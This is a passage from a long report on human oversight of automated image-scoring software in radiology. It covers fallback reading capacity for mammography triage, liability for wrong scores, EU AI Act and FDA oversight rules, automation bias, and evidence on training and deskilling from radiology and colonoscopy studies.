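Subtracting the second line from the first gives r ≈ 0.48 years, and then s ≈ 0.40. The software is probably a little more precise than one reader, so a radiologist who routinely replaced its rating with their own would make the ratings slightly worse.

Thodberg and colleagues surveyed 282 radiologists in European departments that already used the program, and 97 replied. Of these, 17% no longer looked at the image when they needed a bone age, and 33% said they let the software take over the rating completely. Forty percent never overrode the result, and 43% did so in fewer than 5% of cases. The survey doesn't show whether those who never overrode it checked every rating and agreed or didn't check at all. But only 14% said they needed to look at the image to make sure the bone age was right.

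A much larger share, 60%, still looked at the image for signs of disease, such as a skeletal disorder or Turner syndrome. In effect, the software measured maturity and the radiologist looked for anything else that might be wrong. Thodberg and colleagues recommend this arrangement and advise hormone specialists against bypassing the radiologist, because the program could give a correct bone age for a child whose bone disease nobody notices.

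Only 6% of those who let the software take over worked in a department that had tested it locally, compared with 20% of the others. The survey probably overstates satisfaction, since it covered only existing customers and Visiana's staff helped to write it. But it still shows that many users stop checking scores after years of good results, even where they are free to override them.

### Who reads when the software stops

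A screening program can return to human reading only if it has the staff to do it. The table compares three ways of using software with having two radiologists read every mammogram, in a program that screens 50,000 women a year. It leaves out the extra work of settling disagreements.

| Arrangement | Human readings a year | Extra readings a month after a return to double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 100,000 | – |
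| One radiologist and the software read everything | 50,000 | 4,167 |
| Software reports half alone, two radiologists read the rest | 50,000 | 4,167 |
| Software reports half alone, one radiologist and the software read the rest | 25,000 | 6,250 |

Suppose the program lets the software report half the mammograms alone and has two radiologists read the rest. If ATMON or a similar system returns the program to full human reading, the radiologists' workload will double, adding about 4,200 readings a month. At PRAIM's average times of 39 to 67 seconds per reading, the added readings would take 45 to 78 hours. In PRAIM, about 5% of the examinations tagged normal went to a consensus conference and 1.2% led to a recall. At those rates, the radiologists would also have about 107 more conference cases and 24 more recalls a month.

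A program could probably manage this for a few weeks if it has kept its radiologists, but not if it has cut staff to match the lower workload, because nobody can hire and train screening radiologists in a month. A shortage of radiologists makes autonomous triage attractive but also hard to reverse. Nash and colleagues put Britain's shortage at 30% and expect it to reach 40% by 2028.

Borrowing readers from another site works if the fault is local, such as a problem with one hospital's scanner, but not if a bad software update affects every site at once. Vara says its software handles more than 250,000 screenings a month in Germany. If all of those sites let it report half their mammograms alone and then had to stop, radiologists would have 250,000 more readings a month, or 2,700 to 4,700 hours of work.

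The program could have one radiologist instead of two read the extra mammograms, which would halve the additional work while ensuring that a person still reads every image. It could also pay an outside reading service, or postpone invitations until the software works again. It could switch to a second product only if it has already tested that product, and a change in the mammography machines might affect both products. Whichever option it chooses, the program needs named readers and a contract before it starts. It could rehearse by switching the software off for one week a year, which would add about 960 readings.

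The software would report about 480 women a week as normal, so if a fault takes a month to detect, nearly 2,000 women may have received a wrong result. If radiologists have to reread all of these women's images, that work adds to the extra monthly load.

Reserve capacity reduces the savings that led the program to adopt the software. But a program without reserve capacity will be tempted to set wide alarm limits or explain an alarm away, because acting on it would stop screening.

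### Dividing the work or keeping a reader on every image

*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* makes the general case for giving radiologists and software separate roles. People tend to miss things because they are tired or distracted, while software tends to fail on unfamiliar images or for lack of context. Since these errors only partly overlap, a clear division of work lets each make up for the other's weaknesses. A radiologist who can see the software's score while reading an image may instead copy its errors.

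PRAIM shows that radiologists gain little from reading mammograms that software classifies as normal. Across both groups, they recalled 3,067 women from these examinations and found 45 cancers, or 68 recalls per cancer, compared with about 7 in the study as a whole. In the program of 50,000 women, two radiologists would spend about 540 hours a year reading the clearly normal half, and would recall about 290 women and find about 4 cancers. A program short of radiologists might well save more lives by using those hours to screen women it currently can't.

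The first reason to keep a human reader on every image is those 4 cancers and the possibility of more. A reader also notices findings outside the software's task, knows the patient's history, and provides a steady supply of readings to compare with the software's. The same review considers final supervision by a radiologist indispensable for patient safety, and recommends sending every borderline case to an expert even where software handles the clear ones.

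Nash and colleagues add that the remaining work becomes harder. If software removes the clearly normal half of the mammograms, the cancer rate in the rest roughly doubles, from 6 to about 12 per 1,000, and the radiologist has fewer easy images between the difficult ones. Radiologists who rarely see normal images may also become less sure of what normal looks like. Patients have doubts too. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

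The protection radiologists add depends largely on how carefully they look. If they know that the software has passed an image and give it only a few seconds, they add less protection than people who argue for keeping them assume.

In the table of readings, having one radiologist and the software read every image requires 50,000 human readings a year, the same number as letting the software report half the images alone while two radiologists read the rest. The first option keeps a person on every image, so if the software fails, each woman still has one human reading while the program finds more staff. The second gives two human readers to the more suspicious half, which contains nearly all the cancers. Autonomous triage saves more work than independent second reading only when a single radiologist reads the remaining half. Returning to double reading from that arrangement would quadruple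 the radiologists' workload.

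## Who answers for a wrong score, and what the law requires of overseers

When a wrong score harms a patient, the signature on the report shows which clinician accepted the score. Courts generally ask whether that clinician took as much care as a competent colleague would have. But the hospital, not the clinician, usually chose the software, set its threshold and decided how many minutes each image gets, and the manufacturer trained the program and stated what it could do.

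The radiologist, the hospital and the manufacturer can all be at fault for the same error. Suppose a program fails to flag a brain bleed. If the bleed is obvious on the scan, a radiologist who reported the scan as normal is still at fault. The hospital shares the fault if it installed an update without checking the flagging threshold, and so does the manufacturer if it knew that the program missed small bleeds and left this out of the instructions. National law determines how a court divides the compensation.

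A 2024 EU directive on product liability treats software as a product, so a patient can claim compensation for harm caused by a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. A wrong score doesn't prove a defect, because a program with a stated sensitivity of 90% misses about one in ten patients who have the disease even when it works as designed.

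Under autonomous triage, no clinician has read the image, so nobody can be at fault for reading it carelessly. Responsibility moves to the manufacturer that sold the software for this use and the screening program that chose to rely on it. The overseer can't be held responsible for each unread mammogram, but can be at fault for ignoring an alarm. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnoses and carry insurance for them.

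### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, divides duties between a "provider" and a "deployer". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as one that develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer as one that uses a system under its authority. For most automated scorers, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that builds its own scorer can be both.

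The strictest duties concern high-risk systems. These include medical software that an independent assessor, called a notified body, has to examine before it goes on sale. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

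- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 doesn't require a clinician to read every image. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems, and it lets oversight vary with the system's risk and autonomy, so it doesn't rule out autonomous triage. But an overseer who never sees a mammogram can hardly decide to override its score, so regulators or courts may have to settle whether the power to stop the whole system is enough.

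Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They argue that its causes don't match the way the Act divides responsibility. A manufacturer can make the bias worse by how prominently it displays a score, and a hospital can do so through the reader's workload and training. Raising awareness may also achieve little, since videos about AI's weaknesses made no significant difference in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment.

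*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, sets out the hospital's duties as the deployer. The hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support." It must follow the manufacturer's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately.

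Hospitals must keep the system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may not be found until the next round, two years later. A hospital that deleted the logs after six months could no longer show what score the woman received or which version of the system produced it.

### The delay to 2028 and the AI literacy duty

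Neither article applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, deferred these duties to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Vara presents its monitoring system as the oversight the Act requires, but that duty has not yet taken effect.

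Some systems will be exempt from these duties for longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that date. New copies of an exempt model are exempt too. Manufacturers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if the design has not changed, but a private clinic could keep using an unchanged scorer indefinitely. Few manufacturers are likely to leave a neural network unchanged for years, though the exemption gives them a reason to delay a redesign.

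The Commission can also narrow some of the duties. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the signed version of the same act, requires the Commission to specify by August 2, 2027 where device law already protects patients equally well. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it could limit the design rules in Article 14 but not the hospital's duty under Article 26 to provide competent overseers.

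The duty to promote AI literacy already applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure their staff were AI-literate. Since July 2026 they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account people's knowledge, experience and training, the setting, and the patients or others affected. Under the new text, they explicitly don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

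Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, explains that the duty extends to contractors and service providers, which would include an outside company that reads a hospital's scans with AI support. But a hospital could probably comply by offering a suitable course, even if some radiologists learned little from it. Until 2028, the Act doesn't require the hospital to check that its overseers are competent.

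### What medical device law requires meanwhile

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies, and most of its duties fall on the manufacturer. The manufacturer must support the product's intended purpose with clinical evidence, collect data on its performance after sale and report serious incidents. A notified body must take part in the assessment of all but the lowest-risk products before the manufacturer can apply the CE mark, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules*. Vara's certificate is for Class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes. The regulation doesn't specify how a hospital should train an overseer or how much time oversight needs.

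The AI Act is being revised. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk requirements would then have applied only if the Commission passed a further act imposing them. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that Parliament and the member states rejected this change on May 7, 2026, so devices remain fully covered.

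The rest of the proposal is still before Parliament. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the health committee kept most of it, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) says the full Parliament will vote in December 2026. Crowell & Moring note that the proposal would move some software into lower risk classes, where notified bodies are less involved. The change could also affect oversight, because a scorer that no longer needed a notified body would no longer count as high-risk under this part of the AI Act.

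### The United States and Britain

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates image-scoring software as a medical device. In January 2026 it relaxed its approach to some decision-support software, but federal law keeps programs that analyze medical images under device regulation.

The FDA decides on autonomous reading product by product. In April 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, which The Next Web describes as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The program checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease in primary care, and no clinician interprets the result. Federal mammography rules require a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram, so autonomous triage in breast screening would need a change to those rules as well as FDA authorization.

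A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The agency's August 2025 guidance describes an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer specifies the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. One such change might be retraining the program on images from a new scanner. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. Scores at a hospital can therefore shift without a new FDA decision, and the hospital has to retest the software itself.

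The FDA's recent documents on monitoring after release mostly contain recommendations and questions. Draft guidance from January 2025 encourages manufacturers to include a monitoring plan in their applications. In September 2025 the agency asked the public how to measure performance in real use and detect drift. Older, binding rules require manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Those rules work best for a device that visibly breaks. If software misses a cancer that surfaces two years later, the hospital may never connect the cancer to the software's error.

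Britain's 2017 radiation rules require the employer to ensure that someone records a clinical evaluation of each medical exposure. They assign such tasks to people the employer has authorized, so a hospital can't simply leave the evaluation to a program.

### Mock juries and the incentive to defer

Researchers have used invented cases to test how jurors would judge a radiologist who disagreed with software and turned out to be wrong, since statutes don't show this. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The other involved a missed abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after a delay in treatment.

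The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI. The other four varied in whether the AI had found the abnormality or missed it too, and in whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that participants were more likely to blame the radiologist when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, they sided with the radiologist about as often as when there was no AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged a radiologist who disagreed with the AI less severely when they knew the AI's error rates.

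The same research group then tested whether the order of work matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a malpractice case. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the AI flagged a brain bleed on a CT scan, but the radiologist judged the scan normal. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury.

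In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice. If the groups were about equal in size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

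These results give radiologists a reason to accept the software's flags. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a flag faces more blame than one who misses the same disease without software, while following a false flag leads to an unnecessary test, which seldom results in a lawsuit. Radiologists have no similar reason to defer when the software marks an image as normal, because they got no extra protection when the software missed the disease too. Fear of liability should therefore lead to more false alarms rather than more missed disease.

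More deference to the software isn't always worse for patients. In PRAIM, the German screening study, radiologists rejected 1,156 of the software's alerts. If these included 22 cancers, as in the earlier estimate, recalling all the women would have caused about 52 false alarms for each cancer found, which is close to break-even if one missed cancer is as bad as 49 false alarms. If they included only two cancers, there would have been 577 false alarms for each. A radiologist afraid of a lawsuit would have the same reason to recall everyone in either case.

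The experiments probably don't predict verdicts precisely. Participants read a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses argue about what a competent radiologist would have done. The radiologist in every case had also missed something, so participants never judged one whose reliance on the software led to needless surgery.

Still, the findings suggest two defenses. A hospital can keep a record of its own error rates from acceptance testing and monitoring. Even among the alerts that radiologists accepted in PRAIM, 81% led to no cancer diagnosis, and a jury that knew this might see a rejected alert differently. Radiologists can also record an opinion before they see the score. They still have to reread the image carefully afterward, because a log may not show whether they did so or just clicked through.

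### Responsibility without control

One objection to these duties is that a clinician who can't evaluate a system is there mainly to take the blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can put clinicians in this position.

The experiments on automation bias support the objection for some errors. British screening readers found far fewer of the cancers the software had missed when they used it than when they read alone, yet in practice they would have signed the reports. Clinicians also can't see a small error in a graded score, or drift that affects every patient equally. The objection is much weaker for visible mistakes, such as when the software has measured an implant.

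Hospitals can respond by giving each duty to someone who is able to carry it out.

| Error | Who can find it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The software measured an implant or the wrong finger | The clinician who reads the image | Visible marks, time to look and the right to override |
| Every score is two points too high | The overseer who reviews many scores | Logs, an audit sample and the authority to suspend the system |
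| An update made the old threshold wrong | The physicist and IT team | Notice of the update and stored test images |
| The program is weak on one type of image | The manufacturer, with reports from hospitals | Data from many sites and a duty to disclose the weakness |
| A rare miss within the expected error rate | Often nobody, until the patient falls ill | A decision in advance to accept the risk, and a way to compensate patients |

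Time is the easiest of these needs to neglect. Suppose a hospital makes a radiologist responsible for auditing a scorer and allows two hours a month. At three minutes an image, the radiologist can reread 40. Finding no errors in 40 images shows only that the error rate is probably below 7.5%. Finding none in a year's 480 images would suggest a rate below about 0.6%. It would be unfair to blame the radiologist for not noticing within a month that the error rate had risen from 1% to 2%. Article 26 mentions competence, training, authority and support but not time, so a hospital should specify the hours when it assigns the role.

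Matching duties to abilities doesn't fully answer the objection. A hospital's division of duties doesn't bind a court, and jurors may still focus on the person who signed the report. The division can also become a formality, for example if an overseer has the authority on paper to suspend a program but the department has no one to read the images without it. It is unfair to blame overseers for errors that nobody could have caught in time, however much training or authority they have. The people who chose the software and its threshold accepted those errors in advance, and they should answer for that choice.

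## What overseers must learn, and how reading skill is kept

What overseers need to know depends on their tasks. A radiologist who reports an X-ray does different work from a physicist who reruns stored images after an update, and neither has to be able to build a neural network. A hospital can therefore start from its list of oversight tasks, work out which skills each one requires, and teach each skill to the people who will use it.

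### From tasks to skills

A radiologist who checks a single score must recognize typical machine errors, which are often unlike human ones. Kitamura, Kline and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, warn users about "distinctly non-human failure modes." A resident may misjudge an erosion but is unlikely to mistake one finger for another, as software can. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* adds that errors in automated ultrasound measurements are dangerous because the wrong number looks plausible. It advises sonographers to check that the software has put its measuring marks on the right anatomy and used the right phase of the heartbeat.

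The radiologist also has to know the positive predictive value of a flag at their own hospital. A radiologist who thinks nine in ten flags are correct, when only one in six is, will mistake too many false alarms for disease, and may later lose faith in software that is working as intended.

Whoever tests a system before use has to judge whether the reference standard can support the manufacturer's claim. Agreement with one radiologist, for example, can't show that the software reads better than radiologists. The tester also has to understand confidence intervals. If the software catches 18 of 20 cancers, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity could be from about 70% to 97%. Someone also has to explain to managers how many extra recalls a lower threshold would cause for each extra cancer it finds.

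Monitoring requires people who can read a control chart, draw an audit sample large enough to answer the question, and find the scanner's software version in an image header. Few people can do all of this, and a department doesn't need anyone who can. It could divide the skills like this:

| Skill | Reporting clinician | Department's lead for AI | Medical physicist or data scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
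| Typical machine errors | Recognizes them on the image | Collects examples and shows them to colleagues | Looks for causes in the equipment and software |
| Predictive values | Knows how often a flag is right locally | Has them updated when the patients change | Calculates them |
| Thresholds | Knows the current one and what it tends to miss | Chooses it with clinicians and managers | Works out the results of each option |
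| Reference standards | Knows what counted as correct in the tests | Judges whether the standard fits the claim | Estimates how far errors in it could distort the result |
| Confidence intervals | Rarely needs them | Uses them to set pass criteria | Calculates them |
| Control charts | Rarely needs them | Reads them and decides what to do | Sets the limits and investigates alarms |
| Sampling | Rereads audit cases without seeing the score | Decides how small a problem the audit must detect | Draws the sample and weights the results |
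| Image files and versions | Knows whom to call | Keeps the list of programs and versions | Reads the headers and reruns stored images |

The lead is usually a radiologist, who needs to know enough statistics to question the physicist's results but not to produce them. For instance, a lead should notice when a report's conclusion about rare errors is based on only 40 images. A small clinic could share a physicist with other sites, but it needs its own lead because someone on site must have the authority to stop using the software.

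Kitamura and colleagues divide people differently, into users, purchasers, physicians who help to develop software, and developers. They list monitoring under purchasers, which is a useful reminder to budget for it. But the person who signs the contract may never look at a chart, so the hospital still has to decide who will.

### Bainbridge's argument

Most of the skills in the table are new to radiologists. The oldest, reading images without help, is the one that automation puts at risk. Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, but its argument applies to anyone who supervises a machine that does their former job.

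Once a machine runs a process, people are left to watch it and to take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than normal running because something has usually gone wrong. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been watching may perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also learn by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. The first people to supervise an automated plant can cope because they used to run it by hand, but their successors lack that experience.

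Bainbridge also cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge argues that if a company installs a machine because it makes better decisions than people, the person who has to check those decisions has "an impossible task." The most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

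In radiology, the clinician takes over the images that the software can't handle, which tend to be the difficult ones. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding things oversight can achieve: taking over when the software fails, catching its errors, and combining human and machine judgment to do better than either alone. A radiologist who can no longer read images without the software can't take over, and will catch only the most obvious errors.

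Bainbridge called it an impossible task to check a machine's decisions as it makes them. Radiology has one advantage over a chemical plant here, because a mammogram stays on file. A colleague can reread it the next week and a pathologist can examine the tissue, so an audit can catch some errors that nobody could have caught during the first reading.

### The comparison with laboratory tests

Many doctors would object that they act on blood tests every day without knowing the chemistry. To use a potassium result, a doctor needs to know the normal range, what can distort the result and what to do if it is high. By the same reasoning, a rheumatologist could use a joint damage score without understanding neural networks or being able to score a film.

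Radiologists probably don't all need to be taught how neural networks learn. A clinician can use a scorer safely with only a rough idea of how it works, provided they know how often its flags are right and where it tends to fail.

It is a poor argument for leaving the software unsupervised, because hospital laboratories employ specialists who do know the chemistry and who regularly test the analyzer with control samples of known concentration. The nearest equivalent in radiology is a physicist with a stored set of test images. A laboratory can prepare a control sample by dissolving a known amount of potassium in water. Nobody can make a hand with a known amount of joint damage, so the test images need scores from people who can read them. If everyone in the field lost that skill, hospitals could still tell whether the software's scores had changed, but would find it much harder to tell whether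 they were right.

*Augmentation or erosion?* also notes that a laboratory analyzer supplies data for the doctor to interpret, while AI often supplies the interpretation. Image scores vary in how much interpretation they include. A joint damage score is fairly similar to a potassium level, because the rheumatologist still has to decide what it means for treatment. A rating of 10 out of 10 for suspicion of cancer already includes most of the judgment that a radiologist would otherwise make.

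How much reading skill a department must keep also depends on what it can do when the machine fails. If a blood analyzer fails, the hospital can send the blood to another laboratory, so doctors don't have to estimate potassium themselves. If breast screening software fails, radiologists have to read the mammograms, so a program with no other fallback must make sure they still can. A department could reasonably let most of its staff forget how to rate bone age if a few people keep the skill and it has another way to get a rating.

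### What the courses cover

Kitamura and colleagues wrote their syllabus for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, the American College of Radiology, the Radiological Society of North America and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Under the syllabus, users should learn what a product's FDA clearance covers, why its performance can drop suddenly, how far to rely on heatmaps, and whom to contact about a problem. Purchasers should learn to evaluate a product before and after installation. The syllabus deliberately leaves open how to teach this.

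Mahmood and colleagues want training to include cases where the software failed as well as cases where it worked, and to continue for as long as the hospital uses the software. They base this on American mammography, where quality rules already require initial and continuing education. They expect manufacturers to help with the training. A hospital should add errors from its own acceptance test, since a manufacturer has little reason to emphasize them.

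Actual teaching has been patchier. Schuur, Rezazade Mehrizi and Ranschaert (2021), in *Training opportunities of artificial intelligence (AI) in radiology*, examined 100 programs for radiologists from 2019 and the first half of 2020 and found that 80% were short, stand-alone sessions. *Responsible AI practice and AI education are central to AI implementation* found in 2023 that most teaching for European imaging staff was sporadic and took place outside formal degrees, though more courses were about to start. *Radiology AI training and assessment* called in 2025 for the Royal College of Radiologists to lead in setting standards. Few British radiologists had experience with AI, and trainees' access to the tools depended on the region where they worked.

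The content of the training doesn't match the tasks very well either. *Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology*, a 2026 review, found that most studies of AI teaching dealt with basic concepts such as machine learning and neural networks, along with clinical uses, ethics and governance. Courses like these raise awareness but don't prepare anyone to set a threshold or investigate an alarm.

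*AI Revolution in Radiology, Radiation Oncology and Nuclear Medicine* cites a survey in which 83% of American residents wanted AI in the residency curriculum. In an international survey, 79% of radiologists and residents agreed, and 57% saw lack of knowledge as an obstacle to using AI. These opinions don't show how many respondents could calculate a positive predictive value from a sensitivity, a specificity and a disease rate. A department can test its own staff in ten minutes with a question like the one at the end of this section.

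### Whether training helps people catch errors

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. The course didn't fully protect them from the model's errors. But because every participant had taken it, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The trial also used text rather than images.

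To answer the question, a trial would train some clinicians and not others, then show both groups the same wrong scores. In Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' mammography experiment, which came close to this design, videos about AI's weaknesses made no significant difference, though watching a video is much less training than practicing on real errors.

In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn to read scans better when software helps teach them. In their first experiment, 336 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital attended a lecture on lung cancer and a 25-minute workshop on ten CT scans. In the workshop, half of them were shown the software's outline of each nodule, the nodule's features and the probability of cancer. Everyone then judged 30 new scans, with or without the software. The researchers knew the right answers from surgery or three years of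 follow-up.

| Workshop | Accuracy without software | Accuracy with software |
|---|---|---|
| Without software | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| With software | 71.0% | 81.3% |

The software alone was right on 25 of the 30 scans, or 83.3%. Trainees who had learned with it did better both with and without its help. Trainees who first used it during the test were more accurate than those who never had it, but they missed more cancers, with a sensitivity of 71% compared with 79%.

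He and colleagues also measured how often trainees overruled the software. On the 25 scans where it was right, those who had trained with it overruled it 16% of the time, and the others 23%. On the five scans where it was wrong, both groups overruled it about two-thirds of the time. The workshop therefore taught trainees to accept the software's correct readings, but it didn't clearly help them overrule its mistakes.

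The researchers did find an advantage when they counted the software as predicting cancer only at a probability of 95% or more. By that measure, trainees who had learned with it overruled its errors 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the others. But the stricter cut-off raises the number of errors from 5 to 13, judging by the sample sizes in the statistical tests. The added errors are cancers the software rated 50% to 95% likely. A trainee who saw a probability of 80% and diagnosed cancer would count as overruling the software, although most people would call that agreement. The result on the original five scans is the better guide, though five is very few.

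### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that people lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspected ones on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced such software, as detailed in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

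Other explanations remain, because nobody randomized the patients. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the published criticisms. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and it covered only 19 doctors. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become less skilled. Advanced growths are less common, though, so a fall in their detection would be harder to see.

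If the effect is real, three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when there was none. That change of habit would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimeters.

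| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used the software was statistically significant. With adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss.

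The two studies also differed in how doctors were using the software. Those in Poland were using it for some patients and not others, while those in Norway had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that lost skill may return once doctors stop using the software. Alternatively, the experienced doctors in Norway may never have come to depend on it, since it didn't improve their detection even while they used it. Some may have disliked or ignored it.

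A radiology department is usually more like the Polish centers, because its software covers some examinations and not others. The Norwegian result is more relevant to a long software outage. It suggests that experienced readers could work alone again without much difficulty, at least if they had used the software for only a fairly short time.

### Radiologists, and trainees who never learn to read alone

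For radiology itself, the evidence is mostly indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched the medical literature up to August 2026 for direct evidence of lost skill and found only the Polish study. Savardi and colleagues put "upskilling or deskilling" in the title of their trial in Brescia, but they measured how residents scored X-rays while the software was available. They didn't test the residents without it afterward, so the trial can't show whether the software had a lasting effect on their skill.

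Trainees risk never acquiring the skill in the first place, which Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls "never-skilling". An experienced radiologist has seen thousands of normal and abnormal images and can sense when something looks wrong. If software does the difficult part from a trainee's first day, the trainee has fewer chances to learn from mistakes on hard cases. Bainbridge had the same concern about the second generation of plant operators. Wu's essay is an opinion piece without data, but the mechanism is plausible. In some European departments, radiologists already leave bone age entirely to the software, and a resident there would probably get little practice at rating it.

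The results from He and colleagues count against keeping trainees away from software altogether. In their second experiment, with 240 other trainees, one group had the software's help on the first 15 scans and none on the next 15. That group did better on the later scans than trainees who had never had the software. Both experiments show that software can help beginners get started, but because they measured skill soon after a single workshop, they can't show what happens to residents who work with it for five years.

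Learning from the same software may also give trainees the same blind spots. He and colleagues calculated how accurate groups of three trainees would be if they decided by majority vote. Groups who had trained with the software and then worked unaided would reach 73.3%, compared with 79.7% if their errors were independent. The gap was slightly smaller for trainees who had never seen the software. A second reader is most useful when they make different mistakes from the first, so a department should want its residents to learn from more than one source.

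### Keeping the skill

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that wasn't possible, and radiology can use both methods.

**Unaided sessions**, in which radiologists read without the software, are the equivalent of running the plant by hand. Patients in these sessions lose the software's help. In MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. If the same difference applied, a radiologist who read 50 mammograms a week without software would find about three fewer cancers a year. Radiologists can avoid this loss by recording an opinion before looking at the score. They still practice reading alone, and the patient gets both readings. Wu recommends the same order for trainees, with the software as a second reader.

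These sessions give little practice with cancer, though. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads 50 mammograms a week will encounter about one cancer every three weeks. The radiologist also needs to learn how each case turned out, because practice without feedback can reinforce bad habits.

**Test sets** work like simulators for radiologists. They can contain many more cancers than routine work, and the reader can see the right answer immediately. *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules* reports that 26 readers' average accuracy without software rose from 68.0% to 71.2% after they studied 3,000 ultrasound cases on their own. The 18 radiology residents among them improved from 69.9% to 74.2%, while the readers from other departments didn't improve significantly. The overall gain is modest for so many cases, and because there was no comparison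 group, part of it could come from taking a similar test twice.

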